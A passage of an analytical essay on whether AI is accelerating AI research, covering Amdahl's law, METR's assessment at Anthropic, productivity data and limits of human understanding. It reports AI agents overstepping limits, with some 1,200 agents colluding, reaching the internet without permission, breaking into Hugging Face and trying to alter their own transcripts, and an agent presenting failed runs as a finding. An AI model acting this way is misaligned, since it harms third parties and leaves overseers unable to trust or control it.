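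These arguments are strongest against Good's picture of a single machine that designs its successor. Chan and colleagues estimate that an AI company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, in a laboratory that already has chips, a scientific literature and human colleagues. That would supply many minds and most of the surroundings. Engineers can also copy an AI, change it and measure the result, which nobody can do with a brain. Unlike a compiler, which applies one fixed method, a research agent can look for new ones.

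Chollet's observation about science is another argument for diminishing returns, which the estimates of r already allow for. His point about surroundings is harder to dismiss, because millions of AI researchers would still have to share the same chips and wait as long as anyone else for the results of a medical trial.

A million copies of a model may also not be equivalent to a research community. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested this by giving six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and comparing their more than 90,000 research proposals with what people in four research areas published in 2026. The proposals could draw on as wide a range of earlier work as the human papers and take up the same tasks and methods, but they rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI rated the proposals furthest below the human papers on chance of success.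 Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so the models had probably not found good directions that people had overlooked.

### Amdahl's law and the human steps

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the whole. Applied to a research project in which people keep some of the steps, Amdahl's law is:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1−h)/s)

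Here h is the share of the original time that the human steps took, and s is how many times faster the rest now runs. Suppose a project takes 100 days, ten of which are human work. If AI does the rest 20 times as fast, the other 90 days shrink to 4.5, and the project takes 14.5 days, 6.9 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days, so it could never become more than ten times as fast.

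| Share of original time that people keep | AI steps 20 times faster | AI steps 100 times faster | AI steps instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 16.8 | 50 | 100 |
| None | 20 | 100 | No limit |

In this example, people's share of the project time rises from 10% to 69%. Making the AI another five times faster would save less than four days. Having an AI do the human steps 20 times as fast would save more than nine days and cut the whole project to five.

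A person in the loop may therefore improve the work and still limit its speed. In the time the team takes for one project, AI alone finishes almost three at 20 times the original speed and about eleven at 100 times. To justify the delay, the person has to make each result better by a similar factor, which grows as AI gets faster. Extra projects don't make up for mistakes if a bad result could do serious harm or if nobody could tell it from a good one, but a company racing its competitors still has a strong reason to accept the mistakes.

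Several researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected this. A professor predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove people by any means. A scientist at a leading AI company said that human time would stop being a constraint once models could judge their own answers well enough. Concern about people losing relevance or employment came up in six of the 25 interviews.

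Amdahl's law treats the human share of the work as fixed, but in practice it could shrink or grow. People might check only a sample of the work, or do their part while the AI does something else, but faster AI also produces more results for people to check. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that only people can do can shrink as AI becomes more capable, which removes the fixed ceiling. Chan and colleagues cite a model by the researcher Tom Davidson and others in which an explosion is possible despite hard-to-automate tasks if automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

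### Research steps that AI still does badly

The experiment Salvaggio relied on gives some idea of what those tasks are. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call their method a shadow evaluation, because an agent works on the same question as a human study without seeing that study. They chose two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for using the model and further credit for experiments. On the conference's six-point scale, the papers' authors gave one result a 2 and the other a 1.

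The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one software bug for them. Of 11 collaborators who had made predictions beforehand, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses were similar to those the human authors had started with.

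The two agents then gave up on their best hypotheses too early. They tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented the results as findings. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model usage budget unspent, although they could see how much was left.

Criticism did not help the agents much. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to reconsider the whole design. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide the signal for training better research agents. But both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether this reviewer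 would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. One experiment was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, and produced nearly all the same failures. Neither model is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so newer ones need to be tested to see whether the weakness persists.

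The research group Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own work. The October round gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. They count this as failure because somebody would still have to find and fix the remaining faults. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that needs judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about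 the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models given the test in November met the employee standard, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. But humans are already doing a smaller share of the work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step.

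In 15 of Field and colleagues' interviews, the researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that producing ideas was easy and that the main difficulty was telling good ones from bad. The sample was not random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while those at universities were more likely to expect major obstacles.

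*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models can tell good research ideas from bad. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues used the scores that the researchers felt confident about to select 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored clearly higher. They estimated that another researcher would choose the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

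With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points, so even the best may have been little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 reached 69% on the pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When two proposals answered the same question, the models may have given too much weight to how closely each proposal fitted the question. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

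The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI is already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. Those predictions can be checked against results, so they are also easier to use for training.

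## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Models would improve no faster than before, however much code AI agents wrote, if a shortage of chips or the steps that people still do limited progress. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find out whether the company's models were improving faster.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessors interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models free of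 charge. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that they lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that, on this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

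The interval reflects only one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny lists METR's two possible explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Only the first would be a reason to doubt the 1.9 estimate. METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

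METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would then have raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times the old pace. According to Lorica, the assessors are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, although they think causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

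Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but it says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that the assessors found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is relevant to the limits from chips and human work, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind it.

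The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), meeting the threshold requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

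### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour speed-up

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than it speeds up progress as a whole. She estimates the speedup for researchers at about tenfold, meaning that they get as much done as if they thought, read and typed ten times as fast. Giving each researcher nine helpers would not be equivalent, because the helpers would get in one another's way.

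Cotra divides progress into two sources, better software and more computing power for training. If each used to supply half, and computing power keeps growing as before, software has to supply three times as much as it did for total progress to double. She puts this multiple at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

This treats the capability index as a steady measure of software and computing power combined, and assumes that faster software progress comes from more research labour. But a single discovery can also raise the pace. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the leading score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused the change.

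Cotra next assumes that software progress depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, rising with the square root of each. With no extra chips, making progress two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times the labour. The exact exponents make a modest difference. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 0.55 for the labour exponent instead of 0.5, which would lower the nine to about 7.4.

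The form of the equation matters more. Cotra's version sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power at 1, while Whitfill and Wu's estimates ranged from about 0 to 2.58. With equal weights, tripling research effort takes about six times the labour if the elasticity is 2, but no amount of labour is enough if it is 0.5. If experiments limit research that tightly, Anthropic's speed-up must have come partly from something else, such as more chips for experiments or ways of learning more from each experiment.

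Finally, Cotra accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. This happens sooner when progress is faster, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. She therefore raises her estimate to about ten, which she calls very uncertain.

The growth equation gives a rough check on that last adjustment. Suppose software efficiency normally triples each year, λ and β are both 1, and AI has kept research at three times its normal pace for four months. Software would then be about twice as efficient as it would have been without the speedup. Maintaining that pace would take twice the research effort. Under Cotra's square-root rule, that means about four times the labour. The table applies the same steps to other starting points, with software and training compute each contributing half of earlier progress.

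| Overall pace compared with before | Software pace this requires | Labour speed-up at the start | Labour speed-up after four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 39 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | about 470 |

On these assumptions, researchers would have to work much more than ten times as fast to double the pace of progress, but only four to six times as fast to reach the 1.4-fold pace for all developers. Tripling the pace would require Anthropic's researchers to work 470 times as fast. Nobody believes they do, so if progress has tripled, the model is wrong. Cotra's argument shows that, if AI is the cause, researchers must have sped up more than progress as a whole, but it can't determine by how much.

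She finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate a speed-up of about twelve times. The strength of that support depends on how well people can judge their own productivity.

### Code, surveys and agent hours

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimated that if researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would rise by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight.

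The answer barely changes if other work is a poor substitute for code. Researchers would then have spent less time coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding more than eight times as productive. Kwa calculates a 23-fold gain per hour at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Researchers would use the time saved for other work, and their total output would still rise 2.75-fold.

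But the eightfold increase in lines of code may overstate the increase in useful code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have written by hand, such as a web page for monitoring an experiment. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and says others at METR disagree.

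Later figures are much larger. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Under Kwa's square-root rule, a 45-fold increase would mean a 6.7-fold gain in research output, which is closer to Cotra's ten. But this estimate depends heavily on how well code can replace other work. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, the gain would stay below fourfold, and even getting close to that would require AI to make coding hundreds of times as fast.

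The share and amount of AI-written code don't measure its quality. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers who reviewed AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests would have rejected about half of them, though the agents were older than today's. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI for coding. Coding became more productive, but finished software did not increase to match. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so human review limited overall output, as Amdahl's law would predict.

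Anthropic also tries to measure research directly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. The estimate also doesn't measure speed, because Claude could lead a quarter of the projects without finishing any of them sooner than people would have.

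Surveys ask workers to estimate the gain themselves. In one that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Some of the extra speed goes into low-value tasks. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described a fourfold gain as very unlikely. Such a gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its employees could fit four hours of work into each hour. METR also considered Anthropic's staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the wording of its questions.

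People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why a second trial could not establish how much better newer tools are. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who did take part probably gained less from AI than those who refused, so the trial would have underestimated the benefit. The early-2025 slowdown therefore doesn't show how AI affects developers in 2026, but their misjudgment of it is a reason not to treat the twelvefold reports as confirmation of Cotra's estimate.

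OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. The figure measures running time, so it means that agents run for a combined 24.8 hours during one eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. An hour an agent spends on a useless approach adds as much to the total as an hour it spends solving the problem. Kahn's (2026) summary in Fortune, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, therefore misdescribes the figure when it says the agents do three days' work for each human day.

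OpenAI also reported that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although the company had more computing power than before. Agents' success rates rose for tasks of every length, but more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, so the gains are evidence that agents augment human researchers, but they don't show how well agents would do alone.

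*The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) update of 18 November, sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. Its outputs include lines of code, experiments and a capability index, but only the index measures the models the research produces.

### Time horizons

Tests of finished models avoid some of these problems. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

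If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it grows enormously, but its percentage growth rate stays constant, so progress is not accelerating. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier version of the chart, so the pace has changed little. The doubling time is also more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

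Models' ability to complete long tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to research, where nobody can look up the right answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving at work that is hard to score, but from a lower level than on tasks with checkable answers.

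*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with figures from inside companies. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from capability scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap comes from his method, which converts scores on one index into horizons on another test. In-house tasks also require knowledge of the company's systems, which benchmark tasks do not. Even so, the gap is large enough that a 27-hour horizon does not show that AI can replace a researcher for three days.

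### Discoveries in the public record

If AI is speeding up research, discoveries should eventually come faster too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in public records up to August 2026, and found very different results by field:

- Reports of security flaws in software rose sharply. The data-transfer tool cURL had nine in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, and the encryption library OpenSSL went from six to 39 by early August.
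- Mathematics probably sped up, but the gain is hard to measure. New papers in combinatorics almost doubled from January to July, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists.
- Seven measures of better algorithms showed no clear change. They included the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware.

Counting discoveries also has problems. Most of the flaws that AI was credited with finding in cURL were minor, and the number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown much more slowly than the number reported. The conclusion about mathematics is already out of date, because in September OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous on those lists.

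The third result is the most relevant to self-improvement, which depends on better algorithms. METR found it puzzling, since researchers had shown in January that a simple AI system could beat the records on five optimisation problems at little cost. One explanation is that AI companies keep such gains to themselves, which they have a strong reason to do. METR notes that Anthropic limits how much its public models help outsiders develop leading language models. The public record could therefore stay flat while progress inside the companies accelerated. Other possible explanations are that AI is less useful for this work, or that too few people have spent money on trying.

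### Other explanations for the acceleration

Capability scores could also rise faster for reasons largely unrelated to AI doing research. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, points out that the earlier jump from reasoning models occurred mainly in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such jump in 2024, but their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company has had one acceleration of similar size, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, so Anthropic's may simply have come from adopting large-scale reasoning training later.

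This fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, which compares Anthropic's recent models with an industry that had already accelerated. It also fits METR's view that other causes contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. METR would have to reply with its reasons for thinking that AI explains most of the acceleration now, but Anthropic redacted those reasons.

More recently, on 24 November, METR reported that pretraining loss at another company, OpenAI, has fallen several times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Pretraining loss measures the errors a model makes in predicting text after the main stage of training. Reasoning training comes after that stage, so its late arrival cannot explain the faster fall. Larger training runs or better data could explain it, and METR says that interpreting the figures properly would take more information.

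Commercial interests make these findings harder to interpret. Anthropic first sold shares to the public two weeks after the assessment appeared, and investors would probably welcome evidence that its models help build better ones. The company also decided which evidence to withhold. But METR did not accept payment, and its staff had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Some of the publicity is also bad for the companies. Kahn reported that when OpenAI published its figures, its chief scientist warned of the dangers and said he hoped for a slowdown.

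More data could distinguish between the two main explanations. If Anthropic had a one-time gain from a new training method, its scores should continue in a straight line at the faster pace. If better models are speeding up the research that produces their successors, the line should keep bending upwards. METR warned in a July 2026 note that capability scores lag behind the research, because research affects them only once a company has trained the improved model. A change in the pace of research in late 2026 might therefore not show in the scores until 2027.

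## How a technology can become incomprehensible to people

Faster AI research would not by itself make technology incomprehensible. The prediction that people will stop understanding advanced technology could mean at least five different things:

- The technology is too large for any one person to know all of it.
- It works, but its parts do not correspond to any concepts people have.
- People can verify that a result is correct without seeing why.
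- New material arrives faster than anyone can read it.
- Understanding it takes concepts that human minds cannot form.

The first four already happen, and none of them requires a designer more intelligent than people. Philosophers dispute whether the last ever happens.

### Knowledge divided among many people

Nobody knows every detail of a space probe. According to *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), engineers handle such complexity by breaking a system into parts that somebody can understand, restricting how the parts affect one another, and doing the same within each part.

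The method can fail where two parts meet. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because one team's software reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, while another team's software read the numbers as newton-seconds. The second program therefore underestimated the effect by a factor of about 4.5, and the probe flew too low over Mars. People on each side understood their own software, but nobody noticed the mismatch. Investigators found it within about a week because they only had to combine existing knowledge.

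If AI agents built some of the parts, there might be no human expert to ask about them. The restrictions on how parts interact would still let an investigator test one part at a time.

### Parts that match no human concept

Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted to know what a circuit would look like without those restrictions. In an experiment he presented in 1996, he used a chip whose connections a computer could rewrite, and tried to produce a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. A program generated 50 random settings for 100 of the chip's cells. It loaded each setting onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the output. It then combined and randomly altered the better settings to make the next 50. After about 4,100 rounds, the best circuit did the task without visible errors. The whole run took two to three weeks.

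The circuit had no clock, although each cell reacts within five billionths of a second and the tones repeat only every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second. Thompson held cells at a constant value, one after another, to see which mattered, and found that only 32 did. A few of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant.

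Three years later, Thompson and Layzell (1999), in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, still could not fully explain how the circuit worked. As far as they could measure, it was inactive during a pulse, but within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended, it had registered the pulse's length. A computer simulation of the circuit did not work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the silicon.

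They did work out how the rest of the circuit turned that tiny difference into a steady output, and found that the unconnected cells lay along the path of signals whose timing was critical. They also showed that the circuit returned to the same stable state in every cycle, so it was very unlikely to start malfunctioning after months of normal use. An engineer could rely on that conclusion without knowing where the charge went.

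Some radio chips also work for reasons their designers cannot explain. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a program developed by Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California. The program divides a chip into tiny squares on up to seven layers, adds or removes metal at random, simulates the result and keeps each change that helps. The layouts look like QR codes. A commercial factory has made some of the chips, and they outperform conventional designs, but Chenna says "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work". His supervisor, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, cannot explain it either.

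Chenna's program uses trial and error on a very large scale, without machine learning. Thompson's was similarly simple. A design that baffles experts is therefore not evidence that a superior mind produced it. AI can also help produce baffling designs. Princeton University (2025) describes chip layouts that its researchers created with AI, which are counterintuitive and outperform traditional ones.

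The physics of all these chips is well known, and a simulation can predict what a layout will do. But designers lack a description that links the physics to the finished chip in terms of familiar components, such as coils and capacitors. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to supply one. Without a calculator or simulator, the model traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts and proposed an equivalent circuit of ordinary components for each. It was less reliable with numbers, and named the intended frequency of only three of the eight layouts that an optimisation program had designed.

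Zhou and Sengupta then gave the model seven designs that had missed their targets. It could change at most twelve squares in each and see five simulations. It improved all seven, and five then met their targets. In one design, it changed only two squares, which disconnected a piece of metal from the ground and connected it to the signal path. It predicted that the signal loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46. Zhou and Sengupta ran each repair once and did not compare the model with a simple search using the same number of simulations. But the model's first edits improved every design, and it made them before seeing the effect of any change, so luck with later attempts cannot fully explain the results. At least some of these layouts have parts that people can name, although finding them takes work.

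Language models themselves are harder to analyze. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed", because it comes from repeating one simple training step many times. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the trained network, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand". He calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and says these results get harder to interpret as models become more capable.

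Pachocki leaves open whether people could ever understand such a system. He says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model applies what it learned to new situations, and are unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. The science is young and may or may not mature in time.

### Correct results without reasons

Some proofs show why a theorem is true. One example is the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, none of them divides the result, so the list must be missing a prime. Anyone who follows this can see why no finite list can be complete, and can try the same method on other problems.

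In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. They proved that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. There are more than 10^2,300 ways to colour that many numbers. They reduced the problem to about a trillion cases, and a computer ruled out every one. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. A program can check the proof, but the proof contains no explanation of why the colouring first fails at 7,825.

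A computer-checked proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the axioms. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this is usually much less work than reading the proof. They then know the theorem is true, but they may have learned nothing else. Computer checking does not cause this problem, since the argument about primes is just as easy to write in a formal language. When an AI produces a computer-checked proof, as happened several times in 2026, mathematicians still have to find out whether it contains an idea they can use or only a very long list of cases.

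### Output that arrives faster than people can read

Even if every line of a program is easy to understand, there may be too much code for people to read. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day, and a colleague needed 15 minutes to review them. If output rose 45-fold, as it has at Anthropic, and the colleague read no faster, reviewing a day's code would take more than 11 hours. The colleague could read a sample or let an AI do the reviewing, but either way, no person would have read most of the code before it reached the company's systems.

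The gap may also widen with time. Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in AI research could lose the expertise, as well as the opportunity, to find and fix problems. A reviewer who has not written code for two years probably reads it more slowly and misses more problems.

Even the records of what AI agents did may be unreliable and too long to read. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

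*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) traces people's inability to keep up with machines to the 1940s, when scientists first gave calculations to electronic computers that worked too fast for anyone to follow. Forecasters and engineers have since learned to trust simulations by comparing the results with measurements. They can do this because they choose the equations and know what question the computer is answering. With AI agents, people may not know what question is being answered, so they may be unable to check the results this way.

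### Whether some concepts are beyond human minds

A monkey cannot learn what an electron is. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that people probably have similar limits. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to any property or theory that it cannot grasp with its ways of forming concepts. Such a property may still be real and natural, as electrons are, and a different type of mind might grasp it easily.

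McGinn thought consciousness was an example. He believed that some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces experience. But introspection reveals only the experience, and studying the brain reveals only more facts about the brain, so he concluded that neither could give people the concept that connects the two.

Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his argument is hard to extend to machines. It depends on the special position of a mind studying its own experience, whereas engineers can measure a device from outside, alter it and see what changes. McGinn also concedes that a long record of failure does not prove that a problem is beyond human understanding. John Locke believed that the true science of matter would always be out of human reach, and McGinn accepts that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

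Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that people can fail to grasp something intuitively and still be able to represent it. Physicists, for example, calculate accurately with quantum mechanics, although many of them say they cannot picture what it describes. A scientific team might likewise have a correct theory that none of its members finds intelligible. This makes cognitive closure less likely, but only if we accept a weaker kind of understanding, close to that of mathematicians who know that a theorem is true but not why.

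The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view to McGinn's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. A brain, like any general-purpose computer, can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. Another mind could therefore understand something beyond people only by being faster or having more memory, and people can make up the difference with writing and computers. Deutsch regards belief in a deeper barrier as equivalent to belief in the supernatural.

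One weakness in this argument is the step from computing to understanding. Given enough time, a clerk could carry out a language model's calculations by hand and still have no idea what the text was about. Deutsch's argument requires that people can invent and understand any explanation, which is a stronger claim than that they can follow any set of instructions. His best evidence is that people now understand electrons and curved space, even though nothing in the lives of early humans prepared them for either. But this evidence includes only successes, because people couldn't identify a concept that no human can form.

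A proof that people could understand in principle may be too long for them to read in practice. Reading the 200-terabyte proof at 3,000 characters a minute, without sleeping, would take about 127,000 years. A computer can read it instead, but then people have only the computer's result. Deutsch could reply that a trillion cases are not an explanation, and that people would understand a real one if it existed. That may be true, but there may be no shorter proof. If "explicable" means explicable in a form people can take in, his claim is nearly true by definition and gives no assurance that people will understand what AI builds.

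Humphreys addresses this gap between principle and practice. He calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know every element relevant to justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A long simulation can be opaque even to somebody who understands each individual step, because there are too many steps. Humphreys therefore does not need to assume, as McGinn does, that people lack the necessary concepts, and Deutsch could accept all of Humphreys's claims about simulations. Humphreys also allows that opacity can disappear, for example if mathematicians solved the equations exactly and nobody needed the simulation anymore. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, adds that a process can be more or less opaque, so understanding half of a mechanism makes it less opaque, as it did with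 Thompson's circuit.

Ted Chiang's very short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table* (*Nature*, 2000) shows how hard it would be to tell whether people can never understand a technology or just don't understand it yet. In the story, genetically altered "metahumans" do all original science and share it directly from brain to brain. Human journals print translations that baffle even the most brilliant human readers. Some human scientists give up, while others become interpreters who decipher metahuman papers, take devices apart to learn how they work, and study a mysterious particle collider from a distance.

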